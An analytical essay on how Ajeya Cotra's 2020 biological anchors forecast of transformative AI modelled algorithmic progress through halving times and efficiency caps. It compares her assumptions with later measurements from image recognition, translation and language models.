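# Algorithmic efficiency in 2020-era AI timeline models and in later measurements

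## How algorithmic progress enters a forecast based on compute

Some forecasts of transformative AI (TAI) estimate when a developer could afford to train it. TAI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The forecaster estimates how much compute, meaning how many arithmetic operations, the training would take, projects how much a developer could pay for in each coming year, and finds the first year in which that would be enough. The best-known forecast of this kind is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated as a draft in 2020. She based her estimate of the required compute on quantities in biology, such as the processing power of the human brain, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

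As researchers find better ways to train models, the compute needed for a given result falls. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for TAI would halve every two to three and a half years, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a halving about every eight months for language models. Cotra's forecast date now looks late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and argues that correcting only the algorithmic term would have brought Cotra's model very close to that range.

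The 2020 assumption about algorithmic progress may have been too slow, but that would not settle how much of the later move to shorter timelines it explains. A wrong input can have a small effect on a model's output, and people may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Training compute and effective compute

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using many examples. Training compute is the number of operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each an addition or a multiplication). For a language model, it is roughly C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took on the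 order of 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Because these numbers are so far apart, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. From 10^23 to 10^26 is three OOM. The same growth rate can be expressed in several units. For example, the *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, lists the growth of training compute for frontier language models as 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 OOM a year.

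Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some reference year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) imagined scaling up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, using more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The efficiency gain is the ratio of the FLOP this would have required to the FLOP the 2018 methods required. Hernandez and Brown put the gain at 25×. The physical compute in the largest runs had grown 300,000× over the same years, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million times. They described the estimate as speculative, but later forecasters kept the method of multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gain.

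Ho and colleagues make the idea more exact with a model in which algorithmic progress makes a network behave as if it had more parameters and more training text than it does. These "effective" parameters and data both grow exponentially, and since compute is proportional to their product, their growth rates add. If effective parameters double in time T_N and effective data in time T_D, effective compute doubles in time T_C, where 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. For example, if both doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. This definition of progress includes better training data as well as better algorithms themselves.

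### From a halving time to a yearly factor

The halving time is the time in which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. When the requirement halves, each operation is worth twice as much, so a halving time for the requirement and a doubling time for efficiency are the same number. A year contains 12/h halvings if each takes h months, and the yearly gain in efficiency is therefore

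yearly factor = 2^(12/h).

A yearly efficiency gain of f× corresponds to a halving time of 12/log₂(f) months. A gain of 3× a year, which some writers call 200 percent growth, means a halving time of 7.6 months, and 10× a year means 3.6 months.

| Halving time (months) | Yearly factor | OOM per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 3.3× |
| 36 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 4× |
| 24 | 1.41 | 0.15 | 8× |
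| 16 | 1.68 | 0.23 | 23× |
| 9 | 2.52 | 0.40 | 256× |
| 8 | 2.83 | 0.45 | 512× |

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 assumes a halving time of 30 months, which is within Cotra's range. Six years contain 2.4 such periods, so efficiency rises by 2^2.4, or about 5×. If another forecaster assumes 8 months, there are nine periods and efficiency rises by 2^9, or 512×. Their estimates of what the same chips can accomplish then differ by a factor of 97, or nearly two orders of magnitude.

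The six-year gain is also more sensitive to small errors when progress is fast. Moving from 42 months to 36 raises it only from about 3.3-fold to 4-fold, but moving from 9 months to 8 doubles it. An error of a month or two therefore matters much more for the later figures than for Cotra's.

### Reading off a date

Epoch AI's visual summary of the biological anchors model compares the compute that TAI would require with the algorithms of 2020 to what a developer can afford, which depends on better algorithms, cheaper computation and greater willingness to spend. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes the forecast date as the point where the amount AI labs are able to spend equals the cost of the training run. The gap closes at the same speed whether algorithmic progress is treated as lowering the requirement or raising the effective budget.

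If effective compute grows at a constant rate, dividing the remaining gap by that rate gives the time needed to close it. In a simple example from his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which extended Cotra's framework, Tom Davidson guessed that AI that could readily perform a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, is about four orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute away from AI that could perform all of them. If the effective compute used in the largest training run grows by 0.5 OOM a year, closing that gap takes eight years. The 0.5 is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. These rates add because effective compute is the product of the three quantities.

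Because the two growth rates add, the number of years by which a wrong halving time shifts a forecast depends on what the forecaster assumed about chips and spending. Davidson's median requirement of 10^36 FLOP is roughly 12 OOM above the 3 × 10^24 FLOP of a run that had already taken place. If physical compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, a 30-month halving time closes a 12 OOM gap in 14.6 years and an 8-month one closes it in 10.4, a difference of about four years. If physical compute grows by only 0.25 OOM a year, the gap takes 32 years or 17 years to close, a difference of about fifteen.

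Cotra's model caps spending at one percent of the GDP of the largest country, because spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. It uses several estimates of the compute needed to train TAI. Their medians range from about 10^28 FLOP, if training takes about what a human brain computes between birth and age 32, to about 10^41 FLOP, if it takes what all nervous systems have computed over evolutionary history. The model outputs a probability for each year, and faster algorithmic progress shifts probability towards earlier years. It assumes that computing power is the bottleneck, which Karnofsky names as a possible source of error. Hiring researchers and finding a workable way to train a model on very hard tasks might be the greater obstacle.

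### What a fixed target leaves out

To calculate a halving time, a researcher picks a fixed level of performance and compares how much compute an earlier and a later model needed to reach it. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes this using a curve of capability against training compute. Better software moves the curve to the left, and the distance it moves is the efficiency gain. If the old and new curves are parallel, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run, so the estimate depends on where along the curve the researcher measures it.

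Such a comparison cannot measure the first appearance of an ability. Hernandez and Brown noted this limitation in their own results. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, did what no earlier system had done, and they did not try to estimate how much compute older methods would have needed to match its accuracy. They suggested that scaling up DQN, a program that had learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more. Nobody is going to run that experiment, so measured halving times don't include this reduction in compute. They concluded that new capabilities are probably a larger part of progress than the gains they could observe. If so, measured rates of progress are too low.

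The same limit applies to the cost of running a model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that the spending needed to reach a target score is finite only if the model can reach that score. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability from efficiency in a model of automated AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the output per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. In this model, more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. Tadepalli objects that models that combine everything into a single quantity imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

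A forecast in effective compute combines everything into a single quantity, as Davidson acknowledges. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI that matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks using the ideas of 2020, if experts had a few years to experiment, and that software progress reduces that amount. On that assumption, new abilities come from more effective compute, and a breakthrough is a large efficiency gain. If the assumption is false, no halving time yields the right date. By Alexander's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected this kind of failure, a change of paradigm too deep to count as algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that no such change has occurred as of 2026. That is decent evidence for the framework so far, though it cannot show that the framework will hold all the way to TAI.

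Fixed targets can also overstate progress at the frontier. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which lets the small model match an existing ability with less compute. Epoch AI's essay notes that if the largest run to date used 10^25 FLOP, distillation does not help a developer with 10^25 FLOP surpass that run. Distillation therefore lowers the measured compute requirement without advancing the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which advances at the frontier come mainly from more training compute and technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier. A halving time measured on models that are catching up may therefore be too short for a forecast about a model that nobody has yet built.

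### Training a model and running one

A developer trains a model once and then runs it every time someone uses it. Running a trained model is called inference, and its cost is separate from the cost of training. Hernandez and Brown measured training efficiency because they cared more about "what systems are possible to produce" than about what it costs to run them. A forecast of when someone could first train TAI also depends on training efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "efficient" more loosely, counting one model as more efficient than another if it needs less training or inference compute for the same performance.

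Training efficiency and inference efficiency seem to have improved at similar rates in image recognition, though Hernandez and Brown had only a couple of data points for inference. The two rates can differ. For example, a developer can train a smaller model on more text, which takes more compute in training but less for each answer. Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, because they produce a long stretch of intermediate text first.

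Most of the striking figures about falling costs are for inference prices. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40× a year. Across milestones, the rate ranged from 9× to 900× a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline of 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and November 2025, partly because they priced the whole benchmark run, including the extra text that newer models generate. To isolate algorithmic progress, they looked at models with downloadable weights, which should carry little markup because any provider can run them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline of about 3× a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose between 3× and 18× a year.

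The remaining 3× a year is close to the eight-month halving time of Ho and colleagues. The match is weak support at best, because Gundlach and colleagues started from dollars spent on running models, and Ho and colleagues from parameters and text used in training them. Even within training, dollars and operations can fall at different rates. In one public contest that Hernandez and Brown cite, the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell 184×, from $2,323 to $12.60, whereas their own count of the FLOP needed for the same accuracy had fallen only 10×. Cheaper chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the hardware also reduce the cost. Anyone who entered such a price series into the biological anchors model as algorithmic progress would count the cheaper hardware twice, since the model already has a term for the price of compute.

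## What Cotra assumed in 2020

Cotra worked on the biological anchors model between May 2019 and July 2020, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She posted it as a draft in September 2020 and warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that its numerical estimates were "very much in flux".

For each of her estimates of the compute TAI would require, Cotra described algorithmic progress with a halving time for the required compute and an efficiency cap, which is a limit on the total reduction that better algorithms could ever bring.

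### Six estimates of the compute required

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute researchers would need to build transformative AI if they had two to five years to work on it with the methods of 2020. Nobody could measure this, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. She worked out six reasonable answers.

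The lifetime anchor gives the lowest estimate of training compute. Cotra put the brain's processing at about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds to reach the age of 32, so the brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in that time. She thought the algorithms of 2020 learned much less efficiently than a child does, since GPT-3 had trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and she multiplied the figure by about 1,000. She then adjusted the estimate because TAI did not yet exist. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost only about a million dollars to train. If a run of that size or somewhat larger were enough to produce TAI, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and less probability to those between 10^23 and 10^27, which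 raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28.

The evolution anchor is at the other extreme. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra estimated that humanity's ancestors together performed about 10^25 FLOP in each of those seconds, assuming the average ancestor had about as much processing power as a nematode worm. The product is 10^41 FLOP.

Most of her weight went to three anchors that estimate the cost of training a neural network with roughly the processing power of a brain. They use the formula

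training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word but might be months for learning to run a research project.

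Cotra took F to be about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, and P to be about 3 × 10^14. In a worked example she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With a horizon of one subjective year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds), these values give 2 × 10^38 FLOP, close to her long-horizon median of 10^38. The median horizon is about nine hours for her medium-horizon anchor and about 32 seconds for her short-horizon anchor. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Compute is proportional to horizon length, and the three anchors together cover horizons from one second to 32 years, a range of nine orders of magnitude.

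The genome anchor uses the same formula, with horizons of a year or more, but only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, and human researchers might manage something similar.

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to one percent of GDP. Epoch AI gives the resulting probabilities of TAI as about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*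 lists the results for 2036 as 2 percent on the conservative inputs, 18 percent on her best guess and 45 percent on the aggressive ones.

### A halving time and a cap for each anchor

The table shows Cotra's assumptions about algorithmic progress. The last column follows from the halving time and the cap, assuming progress continues at a constant rate until it reaches the cap.

| Anchor | Weight | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Efficiency cap (OOM) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) | Years to reach the cap |
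|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 | 2 | 10^26 | 23 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10^31 | 3 | 2 | 3 × 10^29 | 20 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 | 3 | 3 × 10^30 | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 | 3 | 3 × 10^31 | 20 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10^38 | 2 | 4 | 10^34 | 27 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 | 5 | 10^36 | 33 |

The weights add up to 90 percent, and Cotra assigned the other 10 percent to the possibility that TAI would take more compute than any anchor predicts. The weighted average halving time is about 2.4 years, and the weighted average cap is about 3.2 OOM.

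The two medians in the short-horizon row don't quite match the cap. The median requirement falls from 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, a factor of about 33, or 1.5 OOM, whereas a cap of 2 OOM would let it fall to 10^29. Rounding may explain the difference. Epoch AI gives the short-horizon median for 2020 as about 10^32, and if the starting value were 3 × 10^31, between the two published figures, the fall would be exactly 2 OOM. The difference is small compared with the spread of the distribution, which covers many OOM.

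A reduction of one OOM takes about 3.3 halvings, so a cap of m OOM is reached after 3.3 × m × h years, where h is the halving time in years. For example, the medium-horizon median falls from 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^33 in 2030 and 3 × 10^31 in 2040. It then stays constant, regardless of further research.

At constant rates, four of the six anchors, which together carry 70 percent of the weight, reach their caps by 2047. These anchors have no algorithmic progress left by Cotra's median date, so only cheaper chips and higher spending can still bring their TAI dates closer. If the forecast were corrected to use a shorter halving time, each anchor would reach its cap sooner, but the cap would stay the same.

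The caps also help to explain why Cotra's probability of TAI stays below 100 percent. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* says her curve flattens late in the century because algorithms and hardware reach their limits, after which only economic growth makes larger runs affordable. Cotra's optimistic figure for 2020 was 10^17 FLOP per dollar. If hardware becomes six orders of magnitude cheaper, a dollar buys 10^23 FLOP and a trillion-dollar training run uses roughly 10^35 FLOP. This exceeds the final median of every anchor except evolution, whose final median is 10^36. The same essay notes that on the evolution anchor alone, the probability of TAI does not reach 50 percent until about 2090.

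It is less clear whether progress in the model stops abruptly at the cap or slows down before reaching it. In the essay, hardware gains run out after about 50 years, which matches a constant halving time of 2.5 years over six OOM. Algorithmic gains run out after about 45 years, which is longer than any of the times in the table. This mismatch suggests that algorithmic progress slows before the cap and that the stated halving time applies only to the early years. If the medium-horizon requirement took 45 years to fall by 3 OOM, its average halving time would be about 4.5 years, more than twice the stated figure. However, one approximate number in a secondary source is thin evidence for this, and Cotra's stated assumptions give only a rate and a limit.

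Cotra assumed the slowest algorithmic progress, and the lowest limit on total improvement, for the two anchors that require the least compute, lifetime and short horizon. Her algorithmic assumptions were therefore most cautious for the anchors on which TAI could arrive soonest. On the lifetime anchor, the median requirement at the end of the century is 10^26 FLOP. That is a hundred times what she thought a brain computes on the way to adulthood, so in the median case researchers never find a way of learning as efficient as a child's.

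### The separate allowance for breakthroughs

The halving times and caps cover what Cotra called "relatively incremental and steady progress" in architectures and learning algorithms. She treated breakthroughs separately, defining them as discoveries that make training a transformative model broadly feasible when it had been impossible or astronomically expensive.

A trend cannot represent a change of this kind. Suppose that TAI would take 10^60 FLOP with the methods of 2020, far more than any of the anchors predicts. With a halving time of two years and no cap, the requirement would fall by 12 OOM by 2100, to 10^48, which would still be more than anyone could afford. TAI would then arrive this century only if someone found a different method, and a forecaster has to estimate the probability of that directly.

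The allowance leaves out discoveries that greatly reduce the compute an already feasible method needs. For example, someone might find a way to train a medium-horizon model with a thousandth of the compute. Cotra's model could represent this only as a shorter halving time, and it would use up the whole cap of 3 OOM at once. She expected the field to find other routes to TAI eventually. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model understated the chance of TAI at distant dates for this reason, and overstated it at near dates because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation.

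### The evidence behind the halving times

"I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," Cotra wrote at the start of the section, which Astral Codex Ten reprints. She had spent less time on this than on the model's other three main components (the requirement in 2020, hardware prices and spending). Her main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. They also cited a trend from outside machine learning, in commercial software that solves mixed integer programs, a type of optimisation problem. On fixed hardware, the time the software took to solve a standard set of these problems had halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

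The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was *Algorithmic progress in six domains* (2013), in which Grace found fast but noisy improvement in many of the areas studied. Gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. They came mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over a period of years. This supports her decision to model ordinary progress as a steady trend and handle breakthroughs separately.

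Cotra chose not to examine Grace's study in detail. Most of it dated from before the deep learning boom and concerned tasks outside machine learning, and its results were hard to convert into the compute needed for a fixed task. She relied instead on Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of her technical advisors, who knew the results. He thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months, similar to the image-recognition figure but slightly longer.

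Most of Cotra's halving times lie within Christiano's range. The medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors use 24 months, and the short-horizon and genome anchors use 36, at the slow end of the range. Only the lifetime anchor, at 42 months, is outside it. Her figures are also close to Grace's comparison with hardware, if that comparison concerns rates of growth. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, a two-year halving time for algorithms makes algorithmic progress 1.25 times as fast as hardware progress, and a 3.5-year halving time makes it 0.7 times as fast. Hardware may have improved faster in the period Grace studied, in which case the same ratio would imply faster algorithmic progress too. Cotra's assumptions look slow beside the 16-month halving time in the one study that measured deep learning directly, but they would not have seemed especially slow to someone who knew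 only the evidence of 2013.

### Why she assumed slower progress

Cotra started from these measured halving times and lengthened them, mainly because they came from narrow problems with simple, well-defined benchmarks. Large groups of researchers can work directly on such a benchmark, trying changes and keeping those that reduce the compute needed to reach the target score.

Nobody can do this for TAI, because nobody has yet trained a transformative model and seen which changes reduce the compute it needs. Researchers have to improve something else, such as an image classifier or a language model, and hope the gains carry over. If only some do, the compute required for TAI falls more slowly than the compute required for the benchmark.

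Cotra added that a transformative model may need several partly independent abilities, such as vision, language and motor control. If each took a third of the training compute, a discovery that halved the compute needed for vision would lower the total by only a sixth. Halving the total would take comparable progress on all three.

The weight of these arguments depends on how similar the benchmark and the final task are. An improvement to a general architecture can help with vision, language and control together, in which case the division into sub-problems matters little. Cotra described a view on which training a model to predict what comes next would account for almost all of the difficulty, because the model would pick up concepts that transfer to many kinds of work after a little further training. On this view, reducing the compute needed to train language models is already progress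 on most of the transformative task, and the gains should carry over almost in full. She was very uncertain whether the view was right, but it belongs with the short-horizon anchor, to which she gave one of the slower halving times.

### The case for faster progress

Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the measured rates, and that some readers would prefer to shorten the halving times. One reason to shorten them is that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2020. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that researchers have already found the simplest improvements on an easy task, while many remain to be found on a hard one. He cites later work in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with task difficulty. If so, a trend measured on an old image-recognition score is a poor guide to the most capable models, and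 Cotra should have shortened the measured halving times instead of lengthening them.

In her discussion of horizon length, Cotra listed several ways researchers might train a model for long tasks without waiting a long time for feedback. For example, human experts could rate each action by its likely consequences, or a model could learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into longer chains. She thought such methods could plausibly reduce the effective horizon to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040, and that a more accurate version of her timeline model would make short horizons more probable over time.

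Leaving this out could matter a good deal. Compute is proportional to the horizon, so shortening the horizon from nine hours to five minutes lowers the requirement about a hundredfold, with no change to the network's size or the number of examples. This is algorithmic progress in the ordinary sense, and the 2 OOM gain is two-thirds of what the medium-horizon cap allows for the whole century. Cotra may have meant the larger caps on the anchors that require more compute to cover some of it. But neither of the trends she started from included such gains, because classifying images and solving optimisation problems do not involve long-delayed feedback.

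Some early readers suspected that Cotra's rates were too slow. One reviewer, in a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the report's compute requirement as falling by about one order of magnitude a decade, which corresponds to a halving time of three years, and worried that it might fall faster. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, but he did so about two years after her draft and had more data.

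Hobbhahn also objected to how the model handles uncertainty. Cotra gave the 2020 requirement a wide probability distribution but gave algorithmic efficiency and hardware prices single, fixed trends. Her doubts about the halving time therefore did not widen the range of dates in her best-guess forecast, and the 8 percent chance of TAI before 2030 does not account for the possibility that her rate was badly wrong. Alexander suggests that with distributions for these inputs, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as one of the most important terms. Cotra's aggressive and conservative scenarios did some of this analysis, but readers who looked only at the median would have missed it.

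Cotra assumed longer halving times than the 16 months measured for image recognition. On every anchor, this adjustment explains less than half of the gap between her halving times and the eight months that Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models. Over ten years, ignoring the caps, a halving time of 24 months lowers the requirement by 1.5 OOM, one of 16 months by 2.3 OOM and one of 8 months by 4.5 OOM. On the anchors with a two-year halving time, her adjustment therefore explains about 0.75 OOM of a 3 OOM gap. The remaining 2.25 OOM come from the difference between the image-recognition and language-model figures. On the lifetime anchor, where she slowed the rate most, the adjustment explains about 1.4 OOM of a 3.7 OOM gap.

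## Two measurements from image recognition

Cotra started from a 16-month halving time for the compute needed to reach one accuracy score on one collection of photographs. Two years after her draft, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied a different method to the same collection and found a halving time of nine months. Over ten years, the faster rate lowers the compute requirement by 4 OOM instead of 2.3.

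### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

An ImageNet classifier learns from about 1.28 million labelled images and then has to name the object in images it has not seen. When Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet, the right label was among its five best guesses 79.1 percent of the time. They then worked out how much compute 15 later designs needed to reach the same score. They ran open-source code with its suggested settings for most of these designs. EfficientNet's developers supplied the figures for that network, the newest design.

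The compute for a training run is the FLOP per image, times the number of images in the training set, times the number of passes through it. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes at 0.77 billion FLOP per image, and EfficientNet-b0 for 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The ratio of AlexNet's training compute to EfficientNet-b0's is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44.

The table shows eight of the 16 designs. Six of them, all but VGG-11 and ResNet-50, held the record for lowest compute when they appeared. These are the "six models" in Cotra's account of the study. The last column is calculated from the gain and the number of calendar years since 2012.

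| Network | Year | Passes | Billion FLOP per image | Gain over AlexNet | Implied halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× | – |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× | 11 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7× | none (compute rose) |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2× | 31 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× | 17 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× | 14 |
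| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× | 16 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× | 15 |

A 44-fold reduction is log₂(44) ≈ 5.46 halvings. Over seven years, or 84 months, that gives a halving time of 15.4 months. According to Cotra, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the published figure of 16 months is the slope of a curve through all six record-holders. Hernandez and Brown's summary table gives the period as six years, which would shorten the halving time to 13 months.

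Small choices about training also change the result. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×, with a halving time of 17 months. For every model they trained except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule on which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls during training. This often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four without much effect on final accuracy. Before the change, many networks reached AlexNet's score at exactly the 31st pass, when the learning rate dropped tenfold.

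ResNet-50 reaches 92.9 percent on the same test, far above AlexNet, but it reduces the compute needed to reach AlexNet's score by only a factor of 2.2. It is larger than that target requires, and shrinking it reduced the compute by a further factor of 2.1. VGG-11 also ends up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needs more compute to reach any score that AlexNet can reach. The designers of these networks wanted higher accuracy, and a comparison at AlexNet's 2012 score captures little of that improvement.

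Hernandez and Brown worried about this and repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy, which EfficientNet matched about four years later with a tenth of the compute. They reported a halving time of 17 months, although a tenfold gain in four years implies about 14. Both numbers are close to the AlexNet result, so the choice of accuracy level may matter less than feared. However, they checked only one other level, and both comparisons end with EfficientNet.

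### Translation, Go and Dota

The same paper contains much faster results from outside image recognition. The most relevant to language models concerns the Transformer, the network design of 2017 on which the GPT models are based. Hernandez and Brown compared it with Seq2Seq, a neural translation system of 2014, on translation from English to French. Seq2Seq had taken about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller version of the Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 in total and, according to its developers, matched Seq2Seq about 20 percent of the way through. The gain is therefore

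4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61.

That is 5.9 halvings in 36 months, or about one every six months. The Transformer also matched GNMT, a translation system from a year earlier, with a ninth of the compute, which implies a halving time of four months. In the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero needed an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's compute about a year later, which also implies a halving time of four months. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its own system to the same skill with a fifth of the compute. The paper puts the interval between the two versions at two months, which implies a halving time of 25 days, but OpenAI's summary of the work, *AI and efficiency* (2020), puts the interval at three months.

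The Go and Dota results are weak evidence of a field's long-run rate of progress. In each case one research group was refining a system it had just built, and Hernandez and Brown warned that such rates differ in kind from those of a large scientific community. The original Dota system also needed extra compute because the game changed about every two weeks during the ten months of training.

The translation result is harder to dismiss. Even if the Transformer was a lucky jump and researchers made no further progress on the task for three years, the 61-fold gain would have taken six years, which is a halving time of 12 months. Progress would have had to stop from 2017 until about 2022 to lengthen the halving time to the 16 months of image recognition, and until 2026 to lengthen it to the two years on Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

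Even so, a single pair of models is weak evidence, as the image-recognition table shows. Comparing AlexNet only with GoogLeNet gives a halving time of 11 months, comparing it only with ResNet-50 gives 31 months, and comparing it only with VGG-11 gives negative progress. Hernandez and Brown looked for tasks on which researchers generally agreed that progress had been large, so a pair from those tasks was likely to show a large gain. The starting point may also inflate the gain. According to OpenAI's summary, a new capability first takes a great deal of compute, and refined versions then take much less. A comparison that begins with an early demonstration mostly measures that later refinement. The two translation results also don't confirm each other, since both end with the Transformer. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the gain from some innovations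 grows with compute, so a result measured at one scale may not hold at another.

In 2020, this evidence justified a range of halving times that extended well below 16 months, but not a best guess of six months. The case for a wide range was strongest for Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which assumes that TAI is not much harder to train than a language model. She gave that anchor a halving time of 36 months. Hernandez and Brown thought the image-recognition trend probably understated progress on the most capable systems, citing translation and games as the reason, but they declined to extrapolate any of their trends.

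### Fitting a model to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu retrained nothing. They collected the accuracy, training compute and training-set size of about a hundred image classifiers from the original papers, and fitted a statistical model that treats accuracy as the product of two factors:

accuracy ≈ σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₀ + a_year × (year − 2012) + a_compute × ln(compute)

D = b₀ + b_year × (year − 2012) + b_data × ln(data).

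The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. C and D are the logarithms of effective compute and effective data, each measured relative to AlexNet's. If a 2020 network is more accurate than a 2014 network trained with the same compute and images, the model attributes the difference to algorithmic progress between those years.

Doubling the compute raises C by a_compute × ln 2, and a year of algorithmic progress raises it by a_year. Progress therefore matches one doubling in ln 2 × a_compute / a_year years, which is the halving time. The fitted values of a_compute and a_year are 0.154 and 0.159, which give 0.67 years, or about 8 months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to many random resamples of their data, the average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

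That interval is very wide. Ten years of progress lower the compute requirement by about 10 OOM at the fast end and 1.4 at the slow end. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, which Erdil and Besiroglu call consistent with their own result, and the 24 months that Cotra used for three of her six anchors. The data were too few and too noisy to narrow it. Quite different sets of coefficients fitted them almost equally well, and more than half of the networks had trained on the same images, which left the effect of data especially uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because the data could not show whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

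Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit for higher accuracy between algorithms, compute and data. In a nonlinear model, the division depends on the order in which the factors change from their old values to their new ones. If compute increases first, it gets credit for gains that would otherwise go to better algorithms. They therefore averaged each factor's contribution over all six possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. From AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a 2016 network, algorithms account for 71 percent of the improvement and compute for 29 percent. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network with far more training data, algorithms account for 25 percent, compute for 50 percent and data for 25 percent. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the paper, gives the overall division as roughly 45 percent compute, 45 percent algorithms and 10 percent data.

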